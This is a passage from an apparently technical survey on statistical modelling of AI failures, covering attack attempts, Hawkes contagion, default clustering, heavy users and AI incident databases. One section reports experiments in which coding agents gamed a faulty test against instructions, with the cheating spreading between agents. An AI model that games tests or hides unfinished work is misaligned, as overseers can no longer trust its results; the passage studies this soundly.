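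Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models attacked with the same method can also change with the number of attempts, so a single frailty multiplier may not describe which model is weaker. A reference level of attack has to include the number of attempts per request as well as the type of attack.

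In a further test, they gave each request a random number of attempts, averaging 50, to imitate the uneven data that a provider collects from users. Predictions for 200 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini were off by 0.3 to 5.8 points. But the number of attempts did not depend on how vulnerable the request was, whereas real attackers concentrate on what works. With the varied requests in the table, evenly spread attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time. If attackers know which requests are promising and spread their attempts in proportion to θ, the success rate becomes (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), or 25 per cent. Failures per attempt are then 2.5 times as high, although neither the model nor the number of attempts has changed. Counting attempts as exposure therefore removes the attackers' influence only if the log also records what kind of request each attempt was.

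## Failures that are not independent

When one attacker finds a prompt that works, others copy it, so one breach leads to more. Frailty and latent-state models leave this out because they assume that a failure has no effect on later ones once we know the frailty and the pressure.

Suppose an AI service that normally has about 3 failures a day has 30 in one day. A faulty update may have broken a tool that every deployment uses (a common cause), in which case undoing the update would stop all the failures. Someone may have posted a working exploit that 29 other people then tried (contagion), in which case blocking it after its first use would have prevented 29 failures. Or one customer may have run a script that sent the same impossible request 30 times, which gives almost no information about anyone else's failure rate.

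| Source of the burst | Typical pattern in the log | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Many deployments start failing together, in no particular order | Times of updates and outages, and the components that deployments share |
| Contagion | Failures start in one place and follow some link to others | Who could see or copy the earlier failure, and when |
| Heavy use | Most failures come from a few accounts | Account identifiers and the number of requests from each |

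### One weakness in many copies

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) examines three agents that vote on an answer, and counts the system as failed if at least two of them fail. For example, if each agent fails on 5 per cent of tasks and the failures are independent, two or more fail on about 0.7 per cent. If instead a fifth of each agent's failures have a shared cause that makes all three fail at once, the system fails on about 1.5 per cent of tasks, 1 per cent from the shared cause and 0.5 per cent from separate failures that coincide. More agents would remove most of the 0.5 per cent but none of the 1 per cent. Extra agents also do not help when the program that counts the votes fails.

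Agents that run on different models may still share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how much the model itself matters, using 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used mistral-small-24b, both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent. Of the missions where at least one agent failed, both failed on 90 per cent.

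Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no significant further difference. The experiment therefore shows that sharing a model causes some of the joint failures. It may not cause all of them, because some missions are harder for any agent, and the second agent may also fail because it received bad work from the first (contagion).

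The 90 per cent figure is also hard to compare with figures for other pairs. If one agent fails on 40 per cent of missions and the other on 10 per cent, both can fail on at most a quarter of the missions where either fails, however closely their weaknesses match. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that such measures can reverse the order of two conditions when the agents' failure rates differ.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes shared errors with a single correlation ρ between any two agents. If N agents have equally variable errors, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

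N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 100 agents are worth about 4.8 independent agents, and no number of agents is worth more than 5.

Assuming a single correlation is convenient but may be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an analyst fits the wrong model of dependence, a larger sample can make the reliability guarantee worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. They instead consider every pattern of joint failure consistent with the data, but this guarantees very little without data on joint failures. For example, four stages that each work 75 per cent of the time could fail on different missions, so that no mission succeeds. In their four-stage data, ten measured frequencies guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6 per cent, and four further measurements of how the stages performed together raised that minimum to 41.2 per cent.

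### How one failure can trigger the next

A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, describes contagion over time. Each failure raises the intensity, and the increase then fades. Here is its usual form below the latent-state equation for a single unit:

latent state: λ(t) = λ₀ × s(t)

Hawkes: λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−δ(t − tₖ))

The sum runs over all failures at times tₖ before t. μ is the background rate of spontaneous failures, α is the immediate jump in intensity after a failure, and δ is the speed at which the jump fades. In the latent-state equation, failures do not affect s(t).

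Each failure directly triggers α/δ others on average. Those can trigger more, so a spontaneous failure and all those that follow from it total 1/(1 − α/δ) on average. This average is 2 when α/δ = 0.5 and 10 when α/δ = 0.9. If α/δ reaches 1, the average is infinite and the process has no stable failure rate.

Both equations produce bursts, and ordinary summaries of a log may not distinguish them. The service in the earlier illustration had 2 failures on a calm day and 10 on a pressed day. If its state can change at any moment instead of once a day, a Hawkes process with μ = 0.83, α = 1.07 and δ = 1.42 per day has the same average of 3.33 failures a day, the same variance over any period and the same correlation between any two periods.

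The two models nevertheless have very different implications for the operator. In the latent-state model, the service fails twice a day in calm conditions, and preventing one failure does not prevent any others. In the Hawkes model, the service has 0.83 spontaneous failures a day, and each failure triggers 0.75 more on average, so preventing one spontaneous failure prevents about 4 in total.

Contagion and latent pressure are hard to tell apart partly because a failure can be evidence of pressure even when it doesn't cause further failures. In the latent-state illustration, each failure multiplies the odds of pressure by 5. An operator who sees only the log will therefore expect more failures after each one, just as in a Hawkes process. *Financial Mathematics ’08* (2009), a report on a talk by the financial mathematician Kay Giesecke, makes this distinction for companies. A bankruptcy can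 reveal a weakness that similar companies share, or it can directly damage a company that depended on the bankrupt one. Giesecke's example of direct damage was the car parts maker Delphi, whose bankruptcy in 2005 contributed to the near-bankruptcy of its main customer, General Motors.

Quiet periods help somewhat to distinguish the two models. Once the effects of earlier failures have faded, the Hawkes process in the illustration has an 8 per cent chance of no failures over the next three days. In the latent-state version the rate never falls below 2 a day, so the chance is at most 0.25 per cent. But adding a third, quieter state to the latent-state model would remove much of this difference.

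A Hawkes process can also include several types of failure, with a separate α for each pair. In a self-driving car, for example, if the detection module misses an object, the tracking module will miss it too. One α would measure how much a detection error raises the rate of tracking errors, and another would measure the reverse effect. Pan and colleagues recommend such triggering models for field records of AI failures, and want researchers to estimate how failures spread instead of only diagramming it.

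In the *dynamic contagion process*, outside shocks and the system's own failures each raise the intensity, and both effects fade. An analyst who fits this model doesn't have to choose between the two explanations in advance, but still needs data that can separate them.

### Contagion between companies

Corporate defaults are the best-studied test of whether this separation is possible, because the records cover decades and include outside conditions. Duffie and colleagues had explained the excess clustering of defaults with a hidden factor common to all firms. In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) rejected the hypothesis that measured and hidden common factors were enough to explain the clustering of US defaults, and found strong evidence of contagion. After they included contagion, no significant clustering remained unexplained.

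In slides from 2021, *Discussion of “Exploring the sources of loan default clustering”*, Schwenkler compares the competing models by what the intensity of firm i depends on:

- The simplest model uses measured variables for the firm and the economy.
- The model of Duffie and colleagues adds a hidden common factor.
- The model of Azizpour and colleagues also adds the default times of all other firms.

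In forecasts for 1991 to 2012, models that omit the hidden factor tend to understate the risk, and models that omit contagion produce too wide a range of forecasts. In an earlier study of defaults from 1970 to 2006, Giesecke and Azizpour found that contagion and the hidden factor contributed about equally.

The estimated share of contagion depends heavily on how freely the environment can change in the model. Berentsen, Bulla and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling clusters of corporate defaults*, studied 1,065 bankruptcies of large US companies over 393 months, from January 1985 to September 2017. The number of bankruptcies in month t, Yₜ, has a Poisson distribution with mean

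λₜ = aλₜ₋₁ + bYₜ₋₁ + exp(c + βxₜ₋₁)

This is similar to a Hawkes process in monthly steps. The term with b represents contagion, and x is a measured economic variable, which is stock market volatility in their preferred version. They estimate a at 0.683 and b at 0.244, so each bankruptcy directly leads to 0.244/(1 − 0.683) = 0.77 others over the following months. During clusters of bankruptcies, contagion accounts for 75 to 85 per cent of the intensity.

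Berentsen and colleagues then let all the parameters switch between two hidden regimes, as in a latent-state model. The contagion effect fell to zero in the regime with few bankruptcies. In the regime that mostly covers crises, b was 0.073 with a standard error of 0.083, which is not significantly different from zero. In this model, economic conditions accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the intensity during the 2007–08 financial crisis. Contagion still dominated in the two earlier crises, but that finding depends on the same uncertain estimate of b.

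The case for two regimes isn't overwhelming either. The two-regime model raises the log-likelihood from −727.4 to −711.6 but uses six extra parameters. The improvement is large enough to justify them under AIC, but not quite under BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

Annual totals contain even less information. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, used Moody's counts for the 104 years from 1920 to 2023 and compared two forms of contagion. In the cumulative form, which comes from Davis and Lo, k firms first default for their own reasons. Every other firm then defaults with probability

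1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the chance of catching a default from any one of them. With q at 1 per cent, one initial default puts each other firm at a risk of 1 per cent, and ten put it at 9.6 per cent.

The threshold form comes from *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (Torri, Giacometti and Farina, 2026). A single infectious default exposes all firms, and those without immunity default. Further infectious defaults make no difference. A published exploit that works on every unpatched deployment would behave similarly.

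Mori's baseline model has no contagion. Each year has its own default probability, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution on a transformed scale, and firms default independently given that probability. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood, where lower means a better fit. The model in the last column also has no contagion, but it allows a more flexible distribution of yearly default probabilities.

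| Issuers | Changing environment | Plus cumulative contagion | Plus threshold contagion | More flexible environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 431.4 | 413.8 | 431.4 | 430.3 |
| Speculative grade (riskier) | 417.7 | 401.3 | 409.3 | 416.2 |
| Investment grade (safer) | 182.4 | 180.8 | 182.4 | 180.1 |

Cumulative contagion clearly improves the fit for all issuers together and for the riskier ones. Threshold contagion doesn't improve the fit for all issuers together or for the safer ones, and it helps less than cumulative contagion for the riskier ones. This makes sense because a threshold divides years into good and bad ones, much as a changing environment does.

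Most of the variation still came from the environment, and part of the improvement may reflect a change in which firms Moody's rated. Moody's rated an average of 860 issuers a year from 1950 to 1979 and 4,276 from 1980 to 2023, while the average default rate rose from 0.26 to 1.57 per cent. Cumulative contagion with a fixed q predicts higher default rates in larger groups, since there are more firms whose defaults can spread, while the baseline predicts no such link. If Moody's simply began to rate more risky firms, the contagion model would fit better even if no defaults had spread. Mori also cautions that the result holds only against the environments tested, and that a sufficiently flexible one might also account for the effects attributed to cumulative contagion.

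Monthly data support this caution. Mori (2026), in *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation*, fitted a slowly changing hidden default probability to Standard & Poor's default counts from January 1981 to September 2021. Without any contagion, the model reproduced most of the extra variation in totals over periods of up to a year. Fitting contagion directly to those longer totals attributed a growing share of the variation to contagion but made predictions worse. When Mori estimated the monthly path first and then looked for contagion, contagion's share stayed small and predictions improved.

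Contagion between companies therefore probably exists, but its size is much less certain than the first studies suggested. An AI operator who keeps only monthly failure totals would have the same difficulty measuring contagion, and could easily mistake a long wave of attacks for failures that spread. Exact failure times help, and a record of who had access to each earlier failure would help more.

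### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can cause the first failure themselves and see whether others follow. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited workarounds and required agents to report tasks they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

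When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not given it. The first burst of cheating therefore had a common cause, but someone who fitted a Hawkes model to the failure times alone might have mistaken it for contagion.

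Cheating then spread among the agents. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time, so hidden pressure cannot explain the differences. The table shows the share of agents who cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

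| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat has by far the largest effect. For gpt-5.6-terra, one cheat roughly halves the share of agents who stay honest, from 83 to 42 per cent. If each further cheat halved it again, as in cumulative contagion, about 11 per cent would stay honest after three, but 32 per cent did. This is closer to the threshold form, which annual default counts could hardly separate from a changing environment. The pattern could also arise if cheating is easy on some problems and difficult on others.

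Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, but even without it, the code shows them a method that works. Some models were also more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

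The effect lasted as long as the agent's conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The smooth decay e^(−δt) in the Hawkes equation describes this poorly, because the effect depends on whether the cheat is still in the agent's context and not on how much time has passed.

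Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

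That contrast probably overstates the effect of a neighbour. Only six agents per network, far fewer than 11 per cent, could see the planted cheat directly, so much of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. Honest failures likely triggered some of it. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. None of the 3,055 networked agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

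These experiments show that failures can spread between agents, but all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They are therefore weak evidence of how often such a chain starts in deployed systems.

### One account with half the requests

Failures can also cluster because a few accounts make most of the requests. Suppose 1,000 accounts send one request each and another account sends 1,000. If requests from the same account always have the same outcome, these 2,000 requests provide about as much information on the overall failure rate as 4 accounts of equal size.

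To see why, let nᵢ be the number of requests from account i, N the total, and ρ the correlation between outcomes within an account. The effective number of independent requests is

N / (1 + ρ(Σnᵢ²/N − 1))

Here Σnᵢ² is 1,000 × 1² + 1,000² = 1,001,000, and dividing it by N gives 500.5. With ρ = 1, the 2,000 requests are equivalent to 2,000/500.5 = 4.0 independent ones. Weaker correlation also greatly reduces the effective sample size, to about 39 if ρ is 0.1 and about 334 if ρ is 0.01.

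Suppose one account in ten always fails and the rest never do. The small accounts contribute about 100 failures. The failure rate in the log is about 5 per cent if the large account never fails and about 55 per cent if it always fails. The estimate will almost never be near the true rate of 10 per cent.

Giving each account equal weight solves this problem, because the estimate then uses 1,001 accounts. But it measures the failure rate of the average account instead of the average request. The two rates differ if heavy users have harder tasks, or if they are attackers who make thousands of attempts.

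More data may help only slowly if use has a heavy tail. If the share of accounts with more than x requests falls as x^(−τ), the number of requests per account has infinite variance when τ is 2 or less, and an infinite mean when τ is 1 or less. In practice, use has an upper limit, so both are finite, but a log can behave as if they were infinite until it is large enough to include accounts near that limit.

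| Tail of use per account | Accounts needed to halve the standard error |
|---|---|
| Finite variance | 4 times as many |
| τ = 1.5 | 8 times as many |
| τ = 1.2 | 64 times as many |
| τ below 1 | No number is enough |

The table assumes a fixed correlation within accounts. In the last row, the largest account keeps a substantial share of all requests no matter how many accounts join, so chance variation in its failures never averages out.

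If frailty is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, the simple estimate of v from the mean and variance of the counts tends to keep rising as the fleet grows. With τ = 1.5 for frailty, a fleet eight times as large typically gives an estimate about twice as high. One extreme unit can also raise the estimate of v enough to change the estimates for all the other units. With one expected failure per unit, raising v from 2 to 20 increases the weight on each unit's own record from 0.67 to 0.95, so the model barely corrects for luck. If the mean is infinite too, frailty cannot be scaled to average 1.

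Fitting gamma frailty by maximum likelihood will still produce a finite v, because a gamma distribution always has one. The output can therefore look stable even if the assumption is false. It is safer to refit the model without the largest units and see how much v changes.

Cluster-robust standard errors deal with dependence within accounts without a model of its cause. If account i has Fᵢ failures and R is the overall failure rate, the standard error of R is approximately

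√(Σ(Fᵢ − Rnᵢ)²) / N

The cluster-robust formula adds up each account's failures above or below the expected number before squaring the total, so failures that occur together within an account increase the standard error. If 200 accounts send 10 requests each, and one account in ten always fails while the rest never do, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The cluster-robust formula gives the correct value, about 2.1.

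The cluster-robust standard error works only with many accounts, none of them dominant. Suppose the huge account in the example never fails. The ordinary standard error is then 0.5 percentage points and the cluster-robust one is 2.5, but the estimate's true standard deviation is 15. The cluster-robust figure is too low because the huge account pulls R so close to its own rate that its deviation from R looks small.

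The method also leaves the estimate unchanged, so it can't remove the bias that arises when attackers choose weak targets, or separate frailty from pressure. It assumes that accounts are independent, which fails if an exploit spreads between them or an attack wave reaches them all. The operator can then group failures by deployment or by week instead, though this leaves fewer groups. If the weakness is in the weights that all accounts share, there is only one group, which is too few to calculate a standard error.

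## What existing AI incident records can support

California has one of the few public records of AI failures that include exposure. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's roads must report every disengagement and each car's monthly mileage. They must also report each collision within ten days. Since December 2017, the disengagement reports have listed the date and car for each event, so analysts can fit a frailty model.

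### Differences between cars and between months

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, followed 482 cars from four companies for two years from December 2017. In their model, a car's failure intensity on a given day is the distance it drove multiplied by a baseline rate per mile. The baseline can change over time but is the same for all of a company's cars. They also added a gamma frailty for each car and tested whether its variance was zero.

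| Company | Cars | Thousands of miles | Disengagements | Frailty variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.0001 | 0.97 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.0000 | 0.997 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.0000 | 0.99 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.0197 | 0.84 |

The test gave no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others. None of the p-values would be significant even if halved, the usual correction when testing whether a variance is zero.

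The test could have missed moderate differences between cars, because the average car had fewer than two disengagements. A rough calculation that assumes equal mileage within each fleet shows that the data are compatible with a frailty variance of up to about 0.1 for Waymo and up to about 0.25 for the other companies. For comparison, Lindqvist estimated a variance of 0.11 for aircraft air conditioners.

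Low frailty among cars is also unsurprising if a company's cars run much the same software. They would then share most of their weaknesses, as copies of a language model do, and a fleet would be close to a single unit. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much AI systems differ from one another. Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's, but this may partly be because Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco. The data do not include driving speed, type of road or vehicle model, which could also explain some of the difference.

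Pan and colleagues analysed the same 479 disengagements by company and month. They fitted a Poisson model in which the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month, and measured overdispersion with

φ = (1/d) × Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the sum runs over the months and d is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If the counts are Poisson, φ is about 1. If it is larger, Pan and colleagues multiply the standard errors by √φ. The intervals in the table include this correction.

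| Company | φ | Change in rate per month | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The correction moved Waymo's trend from 1.9 standard errors below zero, which looks like a weak improvement, to 1.3. Over two years, the corrected estimate amounts to a 40 per cent fall in the rate, but the interval runs from a 72 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise. Hong and colleagues had counted Waymo among the companies whose cars became more reliable. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

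Together, the two analyses suggest that something affected whole fleets at once. Waymo's cars hardly differed from one another, yet its monthly counts varied about twice as much as Poisson counts would. A shared monthly factor with a standard deviation of about a third could produce this. Hong and colleagues also tried a baseline that could rise and fall freely. It fitted the data for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies with high overdispersion, much better than the simple growth curves did, but made little difference for Cruise and Zoox.

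Such a shared factor is s(t) in the equation with frailty and pressure. It may be outside stress, but a software release, new routes or changed instructions to drivers could also raise or lower the rate of every car in a fleet.

Pony AI's improvement may also reflect a change in which cars did the driving, a problem that larger standard errors do not solve. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. In the fitted model, the company's rate falls from about 10 per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. If those two cars were unusually prone to failure or had unusually hard routes, the rate would have fallen once other cars did most of the driving, even if no car improved. The estimated frailty variance may be zero only because the model attributes the early failures to the date rather than to the two cars.

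### What a disengagement misses

A disengagement can start with a warning from the car or with the test driver's decision to take over, so the disengagement rate depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose two identical cars each get into 10 risky situations per 1,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over in 9 of them and a more relaxed driver in 5, so the cautious driver's car appears almost twice as unreliable. Pan and colleagues point out that the disengagement rate also misses dangerous behaviour that the driver does not respond to.

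The trend in disengagements would be correct if drivers always took over in the same share of risky situations, but drivers may come to trust a car after months without trouble. Disengagements would then fall even though the software had not changed. Disengagement counts are also meaningless for a car without a driver. Collision counts still apply, but collisions are rarer and more severe, and Pan and colleagues warn against combining them with disengagements unless the model accounts for severity.

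Two other gaps limit what analysts could learn from these records with a latent-state model. Companies report mileage by month, and Hong and colleagues spread it evenly over the days, so a busy day can look like a day with a high failure rate. The reports also lack software versions. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same data to plan road tests, with one set of plans for a constant failure rate and another for a rate that changes as the company updates the system. Without version records, an analyst has to assume which kind of rate applies.

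### How public databases collect incidents

Public databases cover many more kinds of AI failure but have no equivalent of mileage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the best-known databases work. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on human editors and on volunteers who submit mainly news articles. When the paper was written, the database had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

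The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). It takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to classify them. It processes news in four-day windows, so it can count a later article about the same event as a separate incident. It also picks up general stories about a trend.

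An incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records the incident and tells someone who reports it. The database must also pick up the report, and the incident must fall within its scope. Suppose that half of the incidents reaching each of these six stages pass it. The database then contains 1.6 per cent of all incidents. If the share rises to 60 per cent at just two stages, the number of recorded incidents grows by 44 per cent with no change in the number of failures.

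Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of cases rose from 2 to between about 10,000 and 110,000, because two of the entries covered large numbers of cases.

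They then used other sources to estimate harm and exposure separately. By their estimate, US users had about 4 million relevant conversations with chatbots in 2024, and the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The total harm grew, but the rate per conversation fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

This calculation uses almost nothing from the incident databases. It takes OpenAI's figures, including the share of users who have such conversations and the share of acceptable responses to difficult ones, and applies them to all chatbots. The falling rate therefore comes from one company's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues give 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell, and 32 per cent to the trend being unclear.

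No trend could be established for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. An analyst who wants to separate vulnerability from attack pressure needs data on these failed attempts, because they show how hard attackers were trying when the system did not fail.

### Corrections for delay, exposure and media attention

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analyzed the AI Incident Database with methods epidemiologists use to track outbreaks when case counts are late and incomplete. They tried to correct monthly counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, and then sorted the months into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" and two "endemic" phases, with and without effective mitigation, to "rare and mitigated". Their main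 test covers 75 autonomous vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, which generated 565 reports.

Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay by dividing a recent month's count by the share of reports expected to have arrived by now. For example, if 60 per cent of reports arrive within a month, 6 recorded incidents become an estimated 10. Reports about vehicles arrived 170 days after the incident on average. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, with a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. They correct only the last six months of data, although by this curve nearly a fifth of reports arrive more than six months after the incident.

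Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure using the miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The database had 39 incidents in that period, against 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents and the miles do not cover the same cars. The incidents come from several jurisdictions and include Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the full series has a case about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The miles come only from California's testing programme. Waymo alone had driven 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, according to a company post they cite.

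The incident rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, while the raw count hardly changed. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but a fall this large could easily occur by chance (p = 0.27).

The analysis of the vehicle data does not correct for media attention, on the assumption that bursts of coverage are short and do not bias the record. The same researchers' later analysis of deepfakes does correct for it, based on Google searches.

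### A hidden Markov model with too few incidents

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a six-state hidden Markov model in which monthly counts are normally distributed within each state. This model suits the data badly because the monthly count is always between 0 and 4, and is 0 in 57 per cent of months.

The height of a normal curve at its centre is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so if a state's curve is centred exactly on 2, the likelihood of the months with 2 incidents grows without limit as the curve narrows. With six states and only five different counts, every count can have its own state. The model then repeats the counts and gives no information about hidden conditions. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is degenerate in this way. They kept six states to match their six phases, and suggest a Poisson version for future work.

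A Poisson version would avoid the collapse but would have little to detect, because the monthly counts are only slightly overdispersed, with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. In the earlier illustration of calm and pressed days, the mean was 3.33 and the variance was 12.2. A negative binomial model with a time trend fits the vehicle incidents barely better than a Poisson model with the same trend.

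Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues give a variance 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently for counts by date of report. One crash can generate dozens of articles, so an analyst who counts articles instead of incidents will find strong clustering caused by news coverage.

Abraham and colleagues assign the phases independently of the hidden Markov model, using fixed rules for the level of the count and its recent trend. Sparse counts make these rules fragile too. A month with a single incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the mean, so raising one threshold to 0.5 standard deviations moves 26 months, a fifth of the series, from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated".

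### The same months in mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars are a good test case for an incident database that relies on journalists, because California's collision reports do not. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records over 85 months ending in February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting the database by two months to allow for delay raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

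They also assigned phases to each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this poor result comes from the method. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months fall in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California's record has no months in that phase, so the two could have agreed in at most the other 39 months (46 per cent).

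Small counts also limit the correlation. Even if journalists covered a constant share of collisions, chosen at random, most of the variation in the database would be chance. The variance is 0.75, of which Poisson noise accounts for 0.62, so the correlation with the true collision rate could be at most about 0.4. The actual correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so the database tracks collisions poorly even allowing for the small counts.

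Collision reports and the AI Incident Database differ most clearly on Cruise. In October 2023, one of the company's driverless taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collision reports fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average count was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, a difference of about two incidents that is not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage. A latent-state model fitted to the database could easily date the start of a "pressed" period to the suspension, when Cruise's fleet had stopped operating.

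Cruise's cars had fewer collisions because they had stopped driving, so the fall in California's record does not show better safety either. To learn whether their failure rate had changed, an analyst would need collisions per mile before the suspension and after a return to the road.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods alone cannot determine the phases from the database, and that experts should interpret the incidents. In their demonstration, they read the reports, excluded Tesla's cars because a human supervises them, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its suspension in 2023. These turning points work well as a history of deployment, but they were chosen on the assumption that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. An expert who starts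 from this assumption cannot discover that a system has become more vulnerable.

### Deepfakes and a doubtful measure of exposure

Abraham and colleagues are more confident about deepfakes, for which they had 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a stand-in for exposure, they used the stars that users had given to eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Older stars count for less, losing half their weight every two years. They modelled the expected number of incidents μ in month t as

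log μ(t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches(t) + log E(t)

where E(t) is the index of stars and "searches" is the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for lasting shifts in the difference between actual and expected incidents, on a logarithmic scale.

They found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. For the remaining 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean. This result held in most of their checks on the settings, including different depreciation rates for the stars. They conclude that the signal is robust enough to be a useful input for experts, but describe it as a measure of reporting relative to tool availability, not of risk per use.

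Stars are a weak measure of exposure. A star is a bookmark, so people can star tools they never run, and many people use tools without starring them. The index also does not include commercial services for cloning voices or generating images.

The robustness checks also provide limited reassurance, because the equation has its own time trend. If true exposure grew faster than the stars by a constant percentage each month, the estimate of b₁ would fall by the same amount and the expected number of incidents would not change. The break can therefore still appear after many changes to the exposure index, even if the index is badly wrong. Such a result also cannot show whether deepfakes became more harmful per use.

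Abraham and colleagues set the model's overdispersion parameter to 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the data better, because low values left too little variation for their method of detecting shifts. The break appeared with both values, but choosing a worse fit to preserve variation makes it harder to treat the remaining variation as a measurement of risk.

They also report that risk fell significantly after TikTok's new policy of August 2020. The database averaged only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so each three-month window they compared would typically have contained about one incident.

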